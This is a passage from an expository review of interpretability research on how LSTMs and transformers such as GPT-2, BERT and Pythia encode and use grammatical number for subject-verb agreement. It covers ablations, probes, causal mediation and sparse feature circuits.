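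Linzen and colleagues then trained an LSTM of the same size only to predict the next word, as a language model does. Its overall error rate was 6.78%, and on the hardest sentences it did worse than chance. They also tested a much larger language model from Google, with two layers of 8,192 units and a billion words of training text. On sentences with a single attractor, its error rate was 28.5%, against 32.6% for the small model. Linzen and colleagues concluded that an LSTM does not learn agreement from predicting words alone and also needs explicit grammatical training.

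For a few constructed sentences, they also plotted the activity of individual units in the network trained directly on verb number. One unit held the number of the main subject, another tracked the most recent noun, and a third showed whether the current word was inside an embedded clause. Units with the same three roles later appeared in a language model that had not been trained directly on number.

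### Nonsense sentences

*Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically* (Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues, 2018) overturned the pessimistic conclusion about language models two years later. The researchers trained LSTMs on about 80 million words of Wikipedia in each of four languages and searched carefully for good training settings. On Linzen's test sentences, their English model made far fewer errors than Google's and came close to the network with grammatical training. They could not tell which difference in training mattered most.

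In the earlier test, a network could sometimes predict the right verb without any notion of a subject. For "dogs in the neighbourhood often bark", it could predict "bark" because dogs bark and neighbourhoods do not. Gulordava and colleagues therefore replaced every content word with a random word of the same category and form. "It presents the case for marriage equality and states" became "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds". The grammar still requires a singular verb at the end, but the meaning no longer helps the network predict it.

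In Italian the LSTMs chose the right form in 92.1% of the original sentences and 85.5% of the nonsense ones, while Italian speakers scored 94.5% and 88.4%. In English the LSTMs scored 81.0% and 74.1%. A model that counts sequences of up to five words got 63.4% and 43.4% on the same English sentences, so the LSTM was using information from further back. The English result is based on only 41 original sentences from two constructions, and some of them were ambiguous. For example, after "if you have any questions or", both "need" and "needs" are possible, because "needs" can be a noun.

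Across 68 training runs per language, the models that predicted ordinary text better also did better on agreement. Gulordava and colleagues took this to mean that learning some syntax is part of learning to predict words well. Their test doesn't show what that syntax consists of inside the network, because a rule such as "agree with the first noun in the sentence" would work equally well on the nonsense sentences, which keep the original word order.

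### Finding number with probes and nudging it

Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Hood*, trained probes on the English LSTM that Gulordava's group had released. The probes used the activations at each word to predict whether the main verb would be singular or plural. The second layer's hidden state and memory cell were the most informative. Probes on these were right about 90% of the time in sentences where the network went on to choose the correct verb, and 62% to 65% of the time where it chose the wrong one.

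They also trained a separate probe at each position between the subject and the verb and tested it at all the others. A probe trained at the subject did poorly on later words, while probes trained on the words in between worked well at one another's positions. The network seems to encode number in one way at the subject and in another, more stable way over the words before the verb. In sentences where the network chose the wrong verb, the probes were already less accurate at the subject, before any attractor had appeared, and their accuracy fell below chance after the attractor. The errors therefore came at least partly from how the network first encoded the subject.

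They therefore stopped the network just after the subject, compared the probe's prediction with the correct answer, and shifted the hidden state and memory cell slightly in the direction that reduced the probe's error. Then they let the network process the rest of the sentence. Accuracy rose from 78.1% to 85.4% on the original sentences and from 70.7% to 75.6% on the nonsense ones. The test set was small, and the gains amount to three more correct sentences out of 41 and 18 more out of 369.

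The change also carried over to later words, where probes became more accurate, including those that read the network's gates, which the researchers had not altered. Giulianelli and colleagues concluded that the probes had picked up features that the LSTM uses. The result shows that activity along the probe's direction can affect the verb. But they only pushed the network towards the right answer, without testing whether they could push a correct sentence towards the wrong verb, and they had no equivalent of the arbitrary labels that CausalGym later introduced. They also spread the shift over a whole layer, so the experiment could not identify the units responsible.

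### Ablating 1,300 units one at a time

To find them, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, examined the same English network unit by unit. The network turns each word into 650 numbers, passes them through two layers of 650 LSTM units each, and gives a probability to each of 50,000 words.

Sentences from Wikipedia vary in too many ways for this purpose, so Lakretz and colleagues added seven controlled types. The simplest was "the boy greets the guy". The other six separated the subject from the verb with one adverb, two adverbs, "openly and deliberately", "near Pat", "near the car", or "near the car kindly". They varied the number of the subject and of the intervening noun independently, with 600 sentences for each combination. All the sentences used a small set of nouns and verbs chosen to make sense together.

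They then set each unit to zero in turn and measured how often the network still gave the right verb form a higher probability than the wrong one. Zeroing either of two units had an unusually large effect on this accuracy. In the table, a dash means that accuracy fell by less than 10%.

| Material between subject and verb | Subject | Intervening noun | Intact network | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
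|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | singular | none | 100 | – | – |
| None | plural | none | 100 | – | – |
| "openly and deliberately" | singular | none | 98.7 | – | 82 |
| "openly and deliberately" | plural | none | 99.3 | 79.2 | – |
| "near the car(s)" | singular | singular | 99.2 | – | – |
| "near the car(s)" | singular | plural | 87.2 | – | 54.2 |
| "near the car(s)" | plural | singular | 92.0 | 48.0 | – |
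| "near the car(s)" | plural | plural | 99.0 | 78.3 | – |
| "near the car(s) kindly" | singular | plural | 91.2 | – | 54.0 |
| "near the car(s) kindly" | plural | singular | 99.2 | 63.7 | – |
| "near Pat" | plural | singular | 68.9 | 39.9 | – |
| Wikipedia sentences | mixed | mixed | 93.9 | 75.3 | – |

Removing unit 776 hurt only sentences with plural subjects, and removing unit 988 hurt only those with singular subjects, so Lakretz and colleagues call them the plural unit and the singular unit. No other unit had a comparable effect. The damage was confined to sentences where something separates the subject from its verb, so it does not look like general harm to the network. Lakretz and colleagues describe the remaining accuracy on sentences with an attractor as roughly chance level. That is true of the sentences with "near the car", but 63.7% is some way above chance and 39.9% is below it.

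Removing the singular unit made little difference on the Wikipedia sentences, so tests on natural text alone would have identified only one of the two number units.

### How a number unit loads, holds and releases

Each LSTM unit has a memory cell with a value *C*, and three gates control it. At word *t*, the unit computes

C<sub>t</sub> = f<sub>t</sub> · C<sub>t−1</sub> + i<sub>t</sub> · C̃<sub>t</sub>

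h<sub>t</sub> = o<sub>t</sub> · tanh(C<sub>t</sub>)

Here C̃<sub>t</sub> is a candidate value between −1 and 1 that the network computes from the current word and its previous state. The forget gate *f*, the input gate *i* and the output gate *o* each lie between 0 and 1. Despite its name, the forget gate keeps all of the old content when its value is 1 and erases it when its value is 0. The input gate determines how much of the candidate enters the cell, and the output gate determines how much of the cell reaches the rest of the network as *h*.

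Take the singular unit in "the boy near the cars greets", with invented numbers. At "boy" the forget gate is 0, the input gate is 1 and the candidate is −0.9, so the cell becomes −0.9. At "cars" the candidate might be +0.9, but now the forget gate is 1 and the input gate is 0:

C = 1 × (−0.9) + 0 × 0.9 = −0.9

The attractor "cars" doesn't change the cell's value, which stays at −0.9. If the gates at "cars" had kept the settings they had at "boy", the cell would have switched to +0.9. Just before the verb, the output gate opens, and *h* is tanh(−0.9), about −0.72. If the unit's output weight is −2 for "greets" and +2 for "greet", the unit adds about 1.4 to the score of "greets" and subtracts the same amount from the score of "greet".

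The recorded activity followed this scheme closely in both units. Each unit stores its own number, singular or plural, as a negative value. Its output weights to the verb forms of that number are also negative, so the stored value raises those forms' scores. The only departure from the scheme was that the input gate did not close completely on the word after the subject. Lakretz and colleagues suggest that this lets the network handle compound nouns, where the second noun carries the number, but they did not test the idea.

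The two units are also connected to each other by positive weights. Because both store negative values, activity in one tends to keep the other from loading a value, which would leave the output layer with a single clear signal.

The ablation and activity results both support this interpretation, and together they are much stronger evidence than either alone. The direct test would be to give unit 776 the value it has for a plural subject, in a sentence whose subject is singular, and check whether the verb becomes plural. In the 2019 study, the only intervention was setting units to zero.

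### Units that follow the last noun

The network still made the verb agree perfectly in "the boy greets" after either number unit was removed, so it must also store number elsewhere. To find out where, Lakretz and colleagues trained a linear model to predict the subject's number from the activity of all the other units when the subject appeared. They then tested the model on the activity at later words, using only sentences where the second noun had the opposite number from the subject.

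The score for the predictions was the area under the curve (AUC), which is 1 for perfect separation of singular from plural, 0.5 for guessing and 0 for getting them exactly backwards. For the other units, the score stayed high until the second noun, then fell to zero because they had switched to that noun's number. The score from the cell of either number unit stayed high throughout.

Ten units in the second layer behaved in this short-range way. Ablating all ten reduced accuracy on the easy sentences, which ablating a single unit had not affected. The drop was significantly larger than for 1,000 random groups of the same size.

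The network therefore contains both of the rules that the theory of agreement contrasts. The short-range units implement "agree with the last noun", and the number units implement something closer to "agree with the subject". Lakretz and colleagues noticed that the number units nearly always held the right value even when the network then chose the wrong verb. They suggest that the short-range units sometimes outweigh the number units, but left that interaction to later work.

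### Tree depth and unit 1150

The number units work only if their gates open and close at the right words, so the network has to distinguish "boy", whose number the cell should store, from "cars", whose number it should not. Lakretz and colleagues looked for units that represent sentence structure, using the depth of the syntactic tree as a proxy. They measured depth as the number of phrases still open at each word. In "Ten really ecstatic cousins of four teachers are quickly laughing", the depth is 1 at "Ten", rises to 6 at "teachers" and drops to 2 at "are". Since depth tends to grow along a sentence, they chose 4,033 words so that a word's position did not predict its depth.

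A regression on the activity of all the units together accounted for 85% of the variation in depth in new data (R² = 0.85). A few units had unusually large weights in the regression, and Lakretz and colleagues ablated them together. Accuracy fell more than when they ablated random groups of the same size, both on the Wikipedia sentences and on most of the controlled sentences with an attractor. The result was marginal (p = 0.052) for a plural subject followed by "near the car". They report the significance of these drops but not their size.

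The activity of one unit, number 1150, rose at the start of a sentence, stayed high until the main verb and then fell sharply. This pattern held when the subject and verb were separated by two adverbs, a prepositional phrase, or a relative clause with its own nouns and verbs. The unit's weights to the forget gates of the number units, 776 and 988, were 8.1 and 11.2 standard deviations above the average of all other weights into those gates. Its weights to their input gates were 16.2 and 7.2 standard deviations below the average. While its activity is positive, unit 1150 therefore pushes the forget gates towards "keep" and the input gates towards "closed". When its activity turns negative at the end of the dependency, it pushes both the other way.

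This is a good explanation of how the gates get their timing, but it is less directly supported than the explanation of the number units. Lakretz and colleagues inferred the control role of unit 1150 from its weights and activity. The ablation that supports the role of the syntax units removed the whole group, and most of the other units in it had no interpretable pattern and no clear connection to the number units. Removing unit 1150 alone had no effect comparable to removing 776 or 988, and they report no separate figure for it. They also did not hold unit 1150 at a positive value after the main verb to see whether the old number would stay in the cell.

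It is also unclear whether the unit represents a tree. Lakretz and colleagues found it by looking for units that predict syntactic depth, but its activity corresponds to something simpler, which is whether the main subject's verb is still to come. A network could track that without representing which phrase is inside which. Lakretz and colleagues claim only that LSTMs have learned structure-based representations "to some extent". *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning* (2020), a review, goes further, describing the units as implementing "a genuine syntax-based rule to track agreement".

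Decoding depth from the LSTM only weakly supports the stronger claim. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) examines small transformers trained on nested brackets and one trained on template sentences with attractors. Probes could recover hierarchical variables from these networks, but the networks did not need those variables to perform the task. The group ablation in the LSTM does at least show that the depth-related units matter for agreement.

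### Two dependencies at once

The subject is the first noun in all seven controlled sentence types. The English ablations on these sentences therefore cannot rule out other researchers' earlier proposal that LSTMs might simply carry forward the number of the first noun. A follow-up by Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues, *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020), provided better evidence from Italian.

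They first checked whether number units were peculiar to one network. They started with the Italian LSTM from Gulordava's group and trained 19 more that differed only in their random starting weights. In 19 of the 20, the most important unit loaded and held number as described above, but the encoding varied. Seven networks had one unit that encoded both singular and plural, with positive values for one and negative values for the other. The rest had a unit for one number only, like those in the English network.

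The Italian mechanism was also less concentrated, and no single ablation brought any of the networks down to chance. With plural subjects and singular attractors, average accuracy reached chance after two units were removed. With more removals it fell to around 10%, because the damaged networks chose the singular almost every time. These networks seem to predict the singular by default, so the units mainly have to encode the plural. The English results may reflect the same default, since removing unit 776 lowered accuracy to 78.3% even when both nouns were plural.

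Gender agreement worked similarly. In a sentence such as "Il ragazzo accanto alla donna è basso" ("The boy next to the woman is short"), the adjective has to match "ragazzo" in gender, and removing three units was enough to bring the networks close to chance.

The activity of the main Italian number unit helps distinguish tracking the subject from tracking the first noun. In "The son says that the friend next to the boy knows", the unit held the number of "son" until "says", returned to baseline, and then stored the number of "friend", which is not the first noun. In "The son that the boy observes avoids", it held the number of "son" past "observes" until "avoids". A rule that stores the first noun's number and releases it at the first verb would have released it at "observes". The unit's behaviour therefore depends on whether a verb belongs to the main clause or to a clause inside it, as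 a linguist would expect if it tracks the subject.

This mechanism can store only one number at a time, so it should fail on some sentences that require two. In "The boy that the farmer near the fathers watches knows the daughters", the network has to retain the number of "boy" until "knows", and in the meantime retain the number of "farmer" past "fathers" until "watches". Lakretz and colleagues predicted that the network would handle agreement on the outer verb but not the inner one, although the outer dependency is longer. Without the phrase "near the fathers", the short-range units could handle the inner verb.

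The Italian network behaved as Lakretz and colleagues predicted. When the two subjects differed in number, it was above chance on the outer verb but below chance on the inner verb, which it usually gave the number of the main subject. It made almost no errors when two long dependencies followed one another. These results are the most persuasive evidence for the number units as a mechanism, because the researchers predicted from a handful of units how the network would fail on sentences they had not used to find those units. However, the evidence concerns only the number units, because the researchers did not look for syntax units in Italian. They assumed that something similar must control the gates because the network handles long dependencies well.

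They gave the same kinds of sentences to 61 Italian-speaking students, who read them word by word and pressed a key when they noticed a mistake. The students also missed more agreement errors on the inner verb than on the outer one. But where the network was below chance, the students were just above it (p = 0.028), and lengthening the inner dependency did not hurt them significantly more. Lakretz and colleagues leave open whether people have a different kind of mechanism or the same kind that can track two dependencies at once.

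In linguistic theory, each verb agrees with its own subject, however deeply the clause is embedded. An LSTM of this kind has a variable for the number of the outermost subject and a rough substitute for the number of any other subject. The label "subject number" fits that variable in most sentences that people write, but not in the sentences that would test whether the network has the general rule.

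### Which parts have been tested in transformers

All of these results come from LSTMs. Researchers have repeated the behavioural tests on transformers more fully than the internal ones. According to Millière, Yoav Goldberg found in 2019 that transformers reached or exceeded human accuracy on the agreement tests where LSTMs had struggled.

Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans*, tested four sizes of GPT-2 and the English LSTM on the nested sentences. On "The keys that the man holds are", the transformers were close to perfect on the inner verb. The LSTM got the outer verb wrong more than 20% of the time, so its number units do not guarantee correct agreement even across a short relative clause. Adding three words, as in "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are", made all the models worse,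 and the transformers fell below chance on the inner verb in one condition.

GPT-2 may not share the LSTM's limit of storing only one grammatical number. The LSTM failed whenever the inner subject differed in number from both of the other nouns, while the transformers fell below chance only when the inner subject was singular and the other two nouns were plural. All the models also made more errors with singular subjects than with plural ones, so a general bias towards plural could explain the transformers' failure without any limit on memory. Lakretz and colleagues did not examine the mechanism in the transformers, and they present the resemblance to LSTMs as an open question.

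Transformers have no forget gates or memory cells, so the account of how units 776, 988 and 1150 work together cannot apply to them directly. Researchers can still test whether a few components carry number, and whether singular and plural have separate representations. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) uses agreement across a prepositional phrase, the sentence type that revealed the LSTM's number units, to look for a circuit in Pythia. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that removing "plural" features from the subject in the 70-million-parameter Pythia model makes it produce singular verbs, while removing the corresponding singular features has less effect. This result is closer to the Italian networks, which predicted the singular once their plural units were removed, than to the English LSTM, which has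 a matched pair of units.

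## Subject number in transformers

An LSTM has to keep the subject's number in a memory cell until the verb, whereas a transformer's attention heads can read it from the subject's vector at any later word. Researchers can still use linguists' account of agreement to form three hypotheses to test in a transformer: that some vector records whether the subject is singular or plural, that this information reaches the place where the model predicts the verb, and that the model takes it from the subject and not from a noun in another phrase or clause.

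A transformer's design does not guarantee that it will learn to make verbs agree with their subjects. *Transformers Generalize Linearly* (2021) reports on transformers that learned to turn past-tense sentences into present-tense ones from examples that fitted both "agree with the subject" and "agree with the most recent noun". On new sentences where the two rules gave different verbs, the transformers followed the most recent noun. The networks that Ahuja and colleagues trained on English-like text followed the subject instead, so researchers have to examine each kind of model to find out which rule it follows.

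### Total, direct and indirect effects

Causal mediation analysis splits the effect of a change according to the route it takes. For example, quitting smoking may improve health partly by reducing the tar that reaches the lungs and partly in other ways. In a language model, the change is replacing the subject "author" with "authors", the outcome is the model's preference between two verb forms, and the possible route, or mediator, is a component such as a neuron.

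- The total effect is the change in the outcome when the subject changes and the whole network responds.
- The indirect effect is the change when the sentence stays the same but the neuron takes the value it would have had with the new subject.
- The direct effect is the change when the subject changes but the neuron keeps its old value.

The indirect effect is activation patching applied to a single neuron. The direct and indirect effects may not add up to the total effect, because later layers combine neurons non-linearly.

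Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, measure the total and indirect effects with a ratio. For a prompt *u* and a verb *v*,

y(u, v) = p(wrong form of v | u) / p(right form of v | u)

Suppose that after "The author" a model gives "confuses" a probability of 0.02 and "confuse" 0.001. Then y = 0.05. After "The authors" it gives "confuse" 0.03 and "confuses" 0.001, so y for the plural prompt is 1/30. To find the effect of changing the subject, we keep counting "confuse" as the wrong form, although it is now the right one. The ratio after the change is therefore the inverse of the plural prompt's own ratio, which is 30. The total effect is the relative change:

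TE = y<sub>swap</sub> / y − 1 = 1 / (y(singular) · y(plural)) − 1 = 30 / 0.05 − 1 = 599

The odds in favour of the right verb are 20 after the singular subject and 30 after the plural one, and the total effect is their product minus one, or 599. If "confuse" is simply a more common word than "confuses", that raises the odds after the plural subject and lowers the odds after the singular one by the same factor, so the total effect doesn't change.

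The indirect effect has the same form, with the ratio from the patched run in place of y<sub>swap</sub>. For a single pair of sentences, adding one to the indirect effect and then taking the natural logarithm gives exactly the ODDS score that CausalGym later used. Finlayson and colleagues instead average the raw ratios over prompts, so a few very confident predictions can dominate the average. If nine prompts each have an effect of 100 and a tenth has 20,000, the average is 2,090.

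### Larger models and longer distances

Finlayson and colleagues applied these measures to five sizes of GPT-2, from 6 to 48 layers, and to two other transformers, Transformer-XL and XLNet. They extended the templates from the LSTM study to six structures, with 300 prompts for each. In two, the verb directly follows its subject, as in "The athlete confuses" or "the lawyers like" in "The friend that the lawyers like". In the other four, the subject and verb have one adverb, two adverbs, a prepositional phrase or a relative clause between them.

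When the verb directly followed its subject, the total effects were between 1,000 and 5,000 for GPT-2 and close to zero for networks with random weights. Adverbs between the subject and verb increased the effects, perhaps because an adverb signals that a verb is coming and raises the probability of the right form more than that of the wrong one. Prepositional phrases and relative clauses reduced the effects. Two adverbs separate the subject and verb by as many words as a prepositional phrase does, so the kind of material matters more than the distance.

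Larger models did not prefer the right form more strongly. The two smallest had the largest effects in sentences with adverbs, and GPT-2 Medium, the middle size, usually had the largest effects in sentences with attractors. Larger models do choose the right verb more often, so accuracy and strength of preference are separate quantities. Because the effects are averages of raw ratios, the ranking of sizes is less certain than the difference between adverbs and attractors.

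GPT-2 Medium gave the correct verb form better odds with plural subjects than with singular ones, in every structure and regardless of the attractor's number. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that the plural form may be the model's default. Word frequency would produce the same pattern, because "approve" is also the infinitive and the form that follows "I", "you" and "we", while "approves" has only one use. Unlike the total effect, these odds depend on how common each form is.

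To find the mechanism, Finlayson and colleagues measured the indirect effect of each neuron and averaged the top 5% in each layer. In GPT-2 and Transformer-XL, the effect rose steadily to the last layer when the verb directly followed the subject. When even one word intervened, it peaked in the first layer and again in the upper-middle layers, then fell to zero at the top. XLNet showed this second pattern in every structure. They conclude that GPT-2 and Transformer-XL have two agreement mechanisms, one for when the subject and verb are adjacent and one for when they are separated, and that XLNet has only one.

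The networks' architecture may explain much of this contrast. GPT-2 predicts the next word from the last layer's vector at the current word, so swapping influential neurons there would almost certainly change the prediction. The zero effect in the last layer therefore implies that the swapped neurons belong to an earlier word, presumably the subject. If the verb comes right after the subject, the subject is the current word, and its vector matters up to the last layer. If an adverb intervenes, an attention head has to carry the number away from the subject in an earlier layer, and later changes at the subject make no difference. XLNet predicts a word from a separate vector at that word's own position, so the effects of swapping neurons at the subject would fall to zero in every structure. These curves could therefore come from a single representation of number that leaves the subject at different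 layers, without two mechanisms.

Overlap between neurons gives some evidence about structure. Finlayson and colleagues counted how many of the top 5% of neurons each pair of structures shared. They compared these counts with a measure of syntactic similarity that they built from features such as distance and the presence of a relative clause. In layer 21 of GPT-2 Medium's 24, similar structures shared more neurons. However, this is the layer that fits best, and they had increased the weight of distance in the similarity measure because the first version gave less intuitive results. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) extends this kind of comparison to other types of agreement.

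Changing the subject's number had no consistent effects on attention heads. When Finlayson and colleagues instead set heads in GPT-2 Small to zero, one head in the first layer mattered in every structure. That head always attended to the second word of the prompt, and a head in the third layer always attended to the fifth. The subject is the second word in most of these templates, so a rule based on position would work as well as one based on subjects.

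### Erasing and reversing the number code

BERT makes it easier to separate the subject from the place of prediction, because the masked verb has its own vector in every layer, and that vector initially contains no information about number.

Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, tested whether BERT needs the number information that a linear probe can find. They trained a probe to separate singular from plural, removed the part of each vector that lies along the probe's direction, trained another probe on the remainder, and repeated this until no linear probe could recover number. The erased directions b<sub>1</sub>, …, b<sub>k</sub> have length one and are perpendicular to one another, and the operation on a vector h is

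h̃ = h − α [(h·b<sub>1</sub>)b<sub>1</sub> + … + (h·b<sub>k</sub>)b<sub>k</sub>]

with α = 1. If h extends 1.5 along one of these directions, it extends 0 along it afterwards.

Lasri and colleagues erased number information from BERT's representations of the Wikipedia sentences that Linzen and colleagues collected, and erased random directions as a control. Erasing number at the subject noun reduced accuracy in any layer up to the eighth, while erasing it at the masked verb reduced accuracy only after the ninth. The number information therefore moves from the noun to the verb in the layers before that. Because the sentences come from ordinary text, the subject's position varies, which makes these results better evidence for the subject noun's role than results from templates.

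Lasri and colleagues blocked attention to trace how the subject's number reaches the verb. Blocking it in a single layer had almost no effect. When they stopped the masked verb from attending to the subject over a range of layers, accuracy fell by at most about 10 points. When they stopped every word from attending to the subject, it fell by up to about 40 points, with the largest drop when they blocked layers 2 to 8. Most of the information therefore passes through other words on its way to the verb. In linguistic theory, agreement relates a verb directly to its subject, but the network computes the relation in steps.

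They also found that BERT stores number differently on nouns and verbs. Erasing the directions a probe learned from verbs did no harm at the subject noun, and erasing those learned from nouns did none at the hidden verb. A probe trained on both kinds of word recovered number from both almost perfectly, but the apparent single number feature was a product of the joint training. Erasing that probe's directions hurt at the noun but had little effect at the verb. Some later computation therefore has to translate between the noun code and the verb code.

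Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, went beyond erasure by using the same formula with a larger α, which pushes each vector to the other side of zero. With α = 2, a vector that extends 1.5 along a direction ends at −1.5. They used α = 5 and eight directions for their main results because this combination had the greatest effect. With α = 5, the same vector ends at −6, four times as far from zero as it started, so the network may be receiving values it would not normally produce. Smaller settings gave the same pattern with smaller effects.

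Hao and Linzen used templated sentences such as "The author that the teacher admires is happy", in which BERT had to choose between "is" and "are". BERT chose correctly in 91.7% of the sentences. After they changed the vectors of all the words in layer 8, it chose wrongly in 84.6%, compared with the 50% expected if they had only erased the information about number. Interventions on BERT models with 25 different random starting points gave similar results. Changing the vectors of words other than nouns and verbs along the same directions did not make BERT worse at predicting those words, whereas changing them along eight random directions multiplied its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 52.8 on average.

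How much the subject's vector mattered depended on the rest of the sentence. In "The author that the teachers admire is happy", only "author" shows whether the verb should be singular or plural. Changing its vector alone in layers 0 to 6 reduced accuracy to almost zero, so the verb followed the subject and not the nearer noun "teachers". In "The author that admires the teachers is happy", the embedded verb "admires" also shows that the author is singular. Changing the subject's vector there had no effect, even when the vector for "admires" was changed too, so BERT evidently spreads the information over further words. Unlike a strict agreement rule, which would choose "is" using only the subject's number, BERT also uses other evidence of what that number is.

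The same study confirms that BERT encodes number differently in nouns and verbs. In layers 10 to 12, directions learned from subject nouns had no effect at any position. When Hao and Linzen learned new directions from the position of the main verb, using them to change that position in layer 12 reduced accuracy to 7.6%. Both studies support the view that BERT encodes number linearly and uses this code, first on the subject and later on the verb. But as in the English LSTM templates, the subject is always the first noun in Hao and Linzen's sentences, so BERT could be using the number of the first noun rather than that of the subject.

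### Moving a verb into a relative clause

In "The skater the officers love is happy", a model has to recognise that "is" stands outside the relative clause "the officers love". If it treated the verb as part of that clause, it should choose "are" to match "officers". In *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021) changed BERT's information about whether a word is inside a relative clause, without changing its information about grammatical number.

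The researchers trained linear classifiers to tell words inside relative clauses from words outside them, and found eight directions for each of five types of clause. All the training verbs were in the past tense, where English verbs other than "be" do not show number. The training data also included sentences such as "My cousin liked the book and hated movies", which has no relative clause but nearly the same words as "My cousin that liked the book hated movies", so the classifiers could not succeed by recognising particular words. The researchers then pushed the hidden verb's vector in one layer towards "inside" or "outside" and compared the probabilities of "is" and "are".

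Pushing the verb towards "inside" raised the probability of an error in layers 5 to 8 of BERT's 12, by up to 14 percentage points in layer 7. The probability of an error was about 8% before the intervention, so the right verb still had most of the probability afterwards. Pushing the verb towards "outside" had the predicted effect only in layers 5 and 6, by at most 2 points, and the error bars before and after overlapped. BERT was already right in about 95% of these sentences, which left little room for improvement. In the sentences BERT originally got wrong, the probability of an error fell by up to 16 points in layer 6.

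The classifiers worked well in all layers, but the intervention affected the verb as grammar predicts only in the middle layers. It had no significant effect on sentences without a relative clause, or on those where both nouns had the same number. Random directions produced no interpretable pattern.

A direction that encodes "this word is in an object relative clause" might reflect only the wording of such clauses. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore also took directions from one type of clause and applied them to sentences with another. The effects went the same way but were smaller, so BERT has both a shared representation of relative clauses and more specific ones. BERT-large showed similar effects in layers 12 to 17 of 24. In three smaller versions of BERT, with 8, 4 and 4 layers, only the push towards "inside" worked as predicted. In the 2-layer version, that push didn't work as predicted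 at any layer.

These results are the best direct evidence that clause structure affects agreement in a transformer, but they do not show that the network represents a boundary in the linguist's sense. The directions could instead encode "this word belongs with the most recent noun", which would be true of most words inside these clauses and would also push the verb towards agreeing with "officers". The transfer between types does not rule this out.

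### Agreement circuits built from sparse features

A neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore use sparse autoencoders, networks that approximate an activation as a sum of a few directions from a very large set. Each direction is a feature, ideally with one recognisable meaning. Marks, Rager and colleagues (*Sparse Feature Circuits*, 2024) trained sparse autoencoders on each layer of the 70-million-parameter Pythia model. Their analysis also included the part of each activation that the features did not reconstruct, between 1% and 15% of its variance.

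Patching every feature one at a time would take too long, so they estimated each feature's indirect effect from a gradient. If the preference for "are" over "is" rises by 0.2 for each unit of a feature, and the feature differs by 3 units between "The teacher" and "The teachers", the estimate is 0.6. They made the estimates more accurate by adding up gradients at ten points between the two values, then kept the features with the largest estimated effects. Unlike researchers using DAS, they did not choose a grammatical variable beforehand, but their sentence pairs differed only in the subject's number, so the choice of data had already singled out that variable.

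They tested the circuits by setting everything outside them to its average value. Fewer than 100 features and reconstruction errors accounted for most of the model's performance, but about 1,500 neurons were needed to account for half. They excluded the first two layers from this measurement because components there respond to particular words and may not carry over to new sentences. *RelP* (2025) reports another search using the same sparse features but a different way of estimating effects.

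For agreement across a relative clause, Marks and colleagues inspected a circuit of 86 nodes. One pathway detects the number of the main subject and promotes verbs of that number. The other also detects the subject's number, but then uses features that respond to the start of a prepositional phrase or relative clause to move the number to the end of that phrase or clause. The circuit overlaps substantially with the one for agreement across a prepositional phrase, and less with those for adjacent subjects and verbs. This description contains all the parts of the linguist's account, but the 86 nodes explain only about a fifth of the model's performance. People also labeled the features by looking at what activates them, and a feature that responds to "that" or "near" after a noun would fit the label "boundary detector" without representing a clause.

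*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* reports that 18 feed-forward neurons and one attention head carry most of the agreement signal in the fully trained 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. The head passes the subject's number along a single direction. The paper identifies the circuit using sentences such as "The key to the cabinet", and the circuit also works with relative clauses and on examples from Wikipedia. The model had learned agreement by step 2,000 of 143,000, when its accuracy was 99.0%, and its final accuracy was 94.8%. The mechanism kept changing after step 2,000. Two attention heads carried the number early in training, and a different head carried it later. A circuit therefore describes a model at one stage of training, even when the model's behaviour hardly changes afterwards.

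### Plural as the marked number

Linguists distinguish two ways of representing number. In a binary system, singular and plural are two values of one feature. In a privative system, plural is a feature and singular is its absence. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, by Jacob Solinsky and Serguei Pakhomov, argues that Pythia-70M uses a privative system.

Solinsky and Pakhomov trained their own sparse autoencoders and looked for features whose values hardly overlapped between singular and plural sentences. They then swapped each candidate's value between paired sentences and measured the model's preference for singular verbs. A score based on a single pair such as "is" and "are" could mix number with tense or aspect, so theirs combines 367 verb pairs and gives less weight to improbable ones. A feature's strength is the share of the gap between two sentences'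 scores that the swap closes. If a plural sentence scores −2 and its singular partner +3, and the swap raises the plural sentence's score to +1, the strength is 3/5, or 0.6.

Most of the noun features that affected the verb were high on plural nouns and low on singular ones. Features for singular nouns appeared only in the longest sentences. The models produced plural verbs mainly by suppressing a feature that favours singular verbs by default. For the two larger models, Google's Gemma-2-2b and Meta's Llama-3.1-8b, Solinsky and Pakhomov tested only the features of the embedding layer, which holds each word's vector before any processing. The table gives the strength of one prominent plural feature in each model.

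| Model | Sentence type | Plural sentence made singular | Singular sentence made plural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | across a prepositional phrase | 0.63 | 0.26 |
| Pythia-70M | across a relative clause | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| Pythia-70M | within a relative clause | 0.74 | 0.19 |
| Gemma-2-2b | across a prepositional phrase | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| Gemma-2-2b | across a relative clause | 0.56 | 0.26 |
| Gemma-2-2b | within a relative clause | 1.10 | 0.37 |
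| Llama-3.1-8b | across a prepositional phrase | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Llama-3.1-8b | across a relative clause | 0.46 | 0.69 |
| Llama-3.1-8b | within a relative clause | 0.88 | 0.96 |

Removing the plural feature had a larger effect than adding it in Pythia and Gemma, but a smaller one in Llama. The autoencoder also affects the result because it favours features that are never negative. Shifting the zero point turns a direction on which singular nouns have −1 and plural nouns +1 into one on which they have 0 and 2. A shortage of singular features is therefore weak evidence that the model represents singular as the absence of plural. The default number seems to vary with the model and the verbs, since GPT-2 had better odds with plural subjects. Solinsky and Pakhomov plausibly suggest that the asymmetry comes from the models' training text.

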